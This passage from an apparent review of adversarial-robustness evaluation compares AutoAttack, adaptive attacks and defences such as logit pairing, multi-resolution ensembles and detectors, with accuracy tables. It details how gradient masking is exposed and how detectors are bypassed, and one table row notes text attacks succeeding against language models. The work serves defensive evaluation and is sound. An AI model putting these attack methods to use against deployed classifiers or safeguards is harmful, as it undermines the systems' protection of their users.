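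Ma and Liang's heartbeat classifier showed the second of the five signs. But a defence can avoid all five and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise researchers for treating these signs as a conclusive test.

### What AutoAttack contains

A PGD test requires a choice of step size and loss function, and a poor choice of either can hide adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune it. It combines four attacks:

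1. A version of PGD that sets its own step length. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the shortest change that crosses into each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that queries the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

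An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

The second attack needs its own loss because gradients of the usual one can round to zero when a network is very confident, as they did with defensive distillation. Suppose the outputs for three classes are 10, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all outputs by 50 changes no prediction, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. In single precision this becomes zero, and PGD stands still. Croce and Hein's loss is

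$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the output for the correct class and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. In the example it equals −6/9, with or without the factor of 50. AutoAttack uses a variant aimed at one wrong class at a time. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against the first attack and only 40.22% against all four.

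Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. These results made AutoAttack an easy standard to adopt, as did the fact that it needs no tuning. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

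### How much the faster methods lost

The next table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The networks differ in design, so the drop in each row is more informative than the ranking.

| Training method | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| YOPO | 87.20% | 47.98% | 44.83% |
| One step from a random point | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
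| Free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Local linearisation | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |

Under stronger attacks, YOPO, single-step training, free training and CURE lost three to five points of accuracy, and PGD training lost three. Their robustness therefore held up about as well as PGD training's, even though CURE never trains on an attacked image. The large drops were in methods that had much higher reported accuracy than PGD training, or little robustness to begin with. Bilateral adversarial training, proposed as a fast method, lost half of its reported accuracy.

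Single-step training looked weaker on MNIST. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' single-step network fell from 88.77% to 82.93%, while that of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%.

The most robust MNIST network in the comparison was trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a verifier proved that no attack within the same perturbation budget could reduce it below 93.32%. A network can therefore withstand strong attacks without being trained on them, if training controls the worst case in some other way.

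### What a single PGD test can miss

The gap between a network's accuracy under one PGD run and under a stronger attack grows with the number of classes. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) measured this gap on robust networks of one design. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 and the attack's running time in seconds.

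| Data | Classes | One run, usual loss | Nine targeted runs | One hybrid run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% (272) | 67.29% (1,938) | 67.44% (275) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% (213) | 38.81% (1,241) | 38.94% (215) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) | 31.40% (648) |

A single PGD run with the usual loss overstated robust accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and by six on Tiny-ImageNet. The hybrid attack starts with the usual loss, takes a few steps away from an unlikely class, and then switches to Croce and Hein's loss. It almost matched the targeted attack in a fifth to a seventh of the time. The speedup was smaller on other networks, where each hybrid attack had five restarts. Even so, there is now little reason to rely on a single run with the usual loss to save computation.

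A single test is also limited because it covers only one budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained one small network on images of clothing with a budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2. Attacked at 0.1, they had similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar average losses after 20 PGD steps (0.388 and 0.440). Attacked at 0.2, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where accuracy was also similar. The results better support the conclusion that a test at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, also criticizes tests at one fixed budget.

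### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. But the test attacks used at most ten steps and were designed to produce a particular wrong class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class, it succeeded 98.6% of the time and accuracy fell to 0.6%. When any wrong class counted, accuracy fell to 0.1%. In plots, the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for that network but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

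The same paper had proposed two methods that need no attack in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly paired clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained both and tested them on MNIST at a budget of 0.3:

| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
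|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Under stronger attacks, accuracy collapsed for both methods that train without an attack, while the two that run an attack during training lost about seven points. The evaluation took up to two million gradient steps per image. A gradient-free attack still left clean logit pairing with 44.8% accuracy, so a failed gradient-free attack does not rule out gradient masking.

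Adversarial logit pairing gave networks some robustness on MNIST but little on harder images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a stronger attack by Mosbach and colleagues reduced a released network's accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding logit pairing to full PGD training on the same dataset raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5%.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that adds almost no computation to training or prediction. It makes four versions of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, and adds noise, small shifts and colour changes. A network takes all four as input at once, and several of its layers each make a prediction.

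A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across layers is zero. It then takes a middling score for each class, such as the third-highest, so that fooling one layer is not enough to change the result. Without adversarial training, the defence had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features. Many researchers associate such changes with real robustness.

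Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the public code and measured 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. (The networks behind the 72% figure were not public.) They then strengthened a PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 network in stages:

1. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%, already below AutoAttack's figure.
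2. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while computing the attack, then using the result on the real defence, lowered it to 32.6%.
3. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered it to 27.5%.
4. More steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The test used 100 images, so the margin of error is about six points, far too small to explain the gap between these results and the original claim. AutoAttack had failed mainly because CrossMax and the noise masked the gradients.

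Attacks can also contain errors. Fort found that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation allowed changes to the images that were ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

They also go too far in claiming that defences without adversarial training or certificates "all end up broken without exception". CURE lost only three points under AutoAttack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty kept 51.58% accuracy on ImageNet. But neither has been tested against an attack as persistent as the one that broke the ensemble, so they deserve less confidence than PGD training.

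### Detectors and abstention

Some defences try to recognise attacked inputs and refuse to answer. An attacker then has two goals, a wrong answer and a low detector score. A suitable attack maximises

$$L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta),$$

where D is the detector's score and λ sets its weight. Suppose the detector rejects scores above 0.5. An ordinary attack may find a change with a very high loss and a score of 0.8, and the defence looks successful. A change with a lower loss and a score of 0.3 could still produce a wrong answer, but an attack that ignores the detector has no reason to look for it.

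A detector can fail even against an attack that takes no account of it. One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined was a detector that measures how an input's distance to its neighbours varies. Under such an attack, it missed adversarial examples on which the classifier was very confident. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten other detectors in 2017. The uncertainty scores of Wiedeman and Wang's electrocardiogram ensembles have not been tested against an attack aimed at them.

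Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason for doubt in 2022. If a system accepts a clean input x and correctly classifies every input it accepts within distance ε of x, someone could turn it into a classifier that is robust within ε/2. Given an attacked input within ε/2 of x, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of the attacked input for one that the original system accepts, and returns the system's answer for that point. The search always succeeds because x is in range, and the answer is correct because every point searched is within ε of x.

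The search could take too much computation to be practical, so detectors may still be useful. But if a detector works at 8/255, a classifier that works at 4/255 must exist. If a detector seems to be far more accurate at 8/255 than the best robust classifiers are at 4/255, its test was probably too weak.

### The methods side by side

The table counts forward and backward passes separately, so ordinary training takes two per update. Robust accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless otherwise noted. Cells are blank where there is no reliable figure.

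| Method | Passes per update | Added work per prediction | Largest input tested | Strongest evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, K steps | 2K + 2 | None | 336-pixel photograph | AutoAttack, 73.71% |
| Free training | 2 | None | 224-pixel photograph | AutoAttack, 41.47% |
| YOPO-5-3 | About 10 | None | CIFAR-10 image | AutoAttack, 44.83% |
| One step (LIET for accuracy) | 4 | None | 224-pixel photograph | AutoAttack, 49.99% |
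| Embedding attacks on language models (CAT) | 20, plus the update | None | | Several text attacks; at least one succeeded on 70% of requests |
| Input-gradient penalty | 5 | None | 224-pixel photograph | AutoAttack, 51.58% (ImageNet, 4/255) |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | | None | CIFAR-10 image | AutoAttack, 38.50% |
| Householder penalty | | None | MNIST digit | AutoAttack, 88.47% (MNIST, relative ℓ2 budget 0.1) |
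| Interval bounds (IBP) | About 4 | None | | Certificate, 35.28% |
| Lipschitz bounds (LipNeXt) | 2, plus work on the weights | None | 224-pixel photograph | Certificate, 22.4% (ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1) |
| Randomised smoothing | 2 | 99 passes for a vote of 100 | 224-pixel photograph | Certificate, 37% (ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1) |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | | Many denoising steps | | Attack with controlled randomness, 16.8% |
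| Noise-to-signal penalty | | None | Electrocardiogram, 270,336 values | PGD, 67.33% (budget 0.01) |
| Decorrelated and partitioned ensemble | 2 | Two extra networks | Electrocardiogram, 288,000 values | PGD, 8.76% (budget 0.05) |
| Clean logit pairing | 2 | None | Tiny-ImageNet image | PGD with 100 restarts, 0.0% (16/255) |
| Multi-resolution ensemble | 2 | Almost none | CIFAR image | Adaptive attack, 10.9% |

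The two electrocardiogram defences were tested on inputs larger than a 224-pixel photograph, but only with attacks that have missed adversarial examples elsewhere. The evidence is therefore weakest for the largest inputs, where there is supposed to be the most reason to avoid adversarial training. Among the methods that train without attacks or certificates, only the input-gradient penalty has scored well under AutoAttack on full-size photographs.

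### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons should give every method the same total computation, including tuning and failed runs. The gradient penalty took 63% as long as three-step PGD training on ImageNet, so a second run to adjust its strength would use up the time saved. PGD training needs tuning too, and a faster method should be allowed to use the time it saves to train a larger network or use more data. The total should also include the computation for the expected number of predictions, since voting and purification move much of the work from training to prediction.

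Comparisons must also use the same attack budget and norm, and should cover several budgets. A method that matches full adversarial training at 2/255 may be less robust than it at 8/255, and a certificate for ℓ2 changes can't be compared directly with an AutoAttack score for ℓ∞ changes.

AutoAttack should be the minimum test, followed by an adaptive attack from people who did not design the defence. The attacker's computation should not be artificially limited because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a network that takes ten times as long to fool is no more robust. The attack should also be tested. When Zhang and colleagues modified the multi-resolution network so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, the original test attack found only 60% of them.

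Comparisons with PGD training should test each method on the same images or signals at several sizes. If a method's robust accuracy trails PGD training's by the same amount at 32 and 224 pixels, while PGD's computation grows 49-fold, the method saves more computation on large inputs for the same loss of robustness. If the gap widens with size, the method may fail on the inputs it was designed for.
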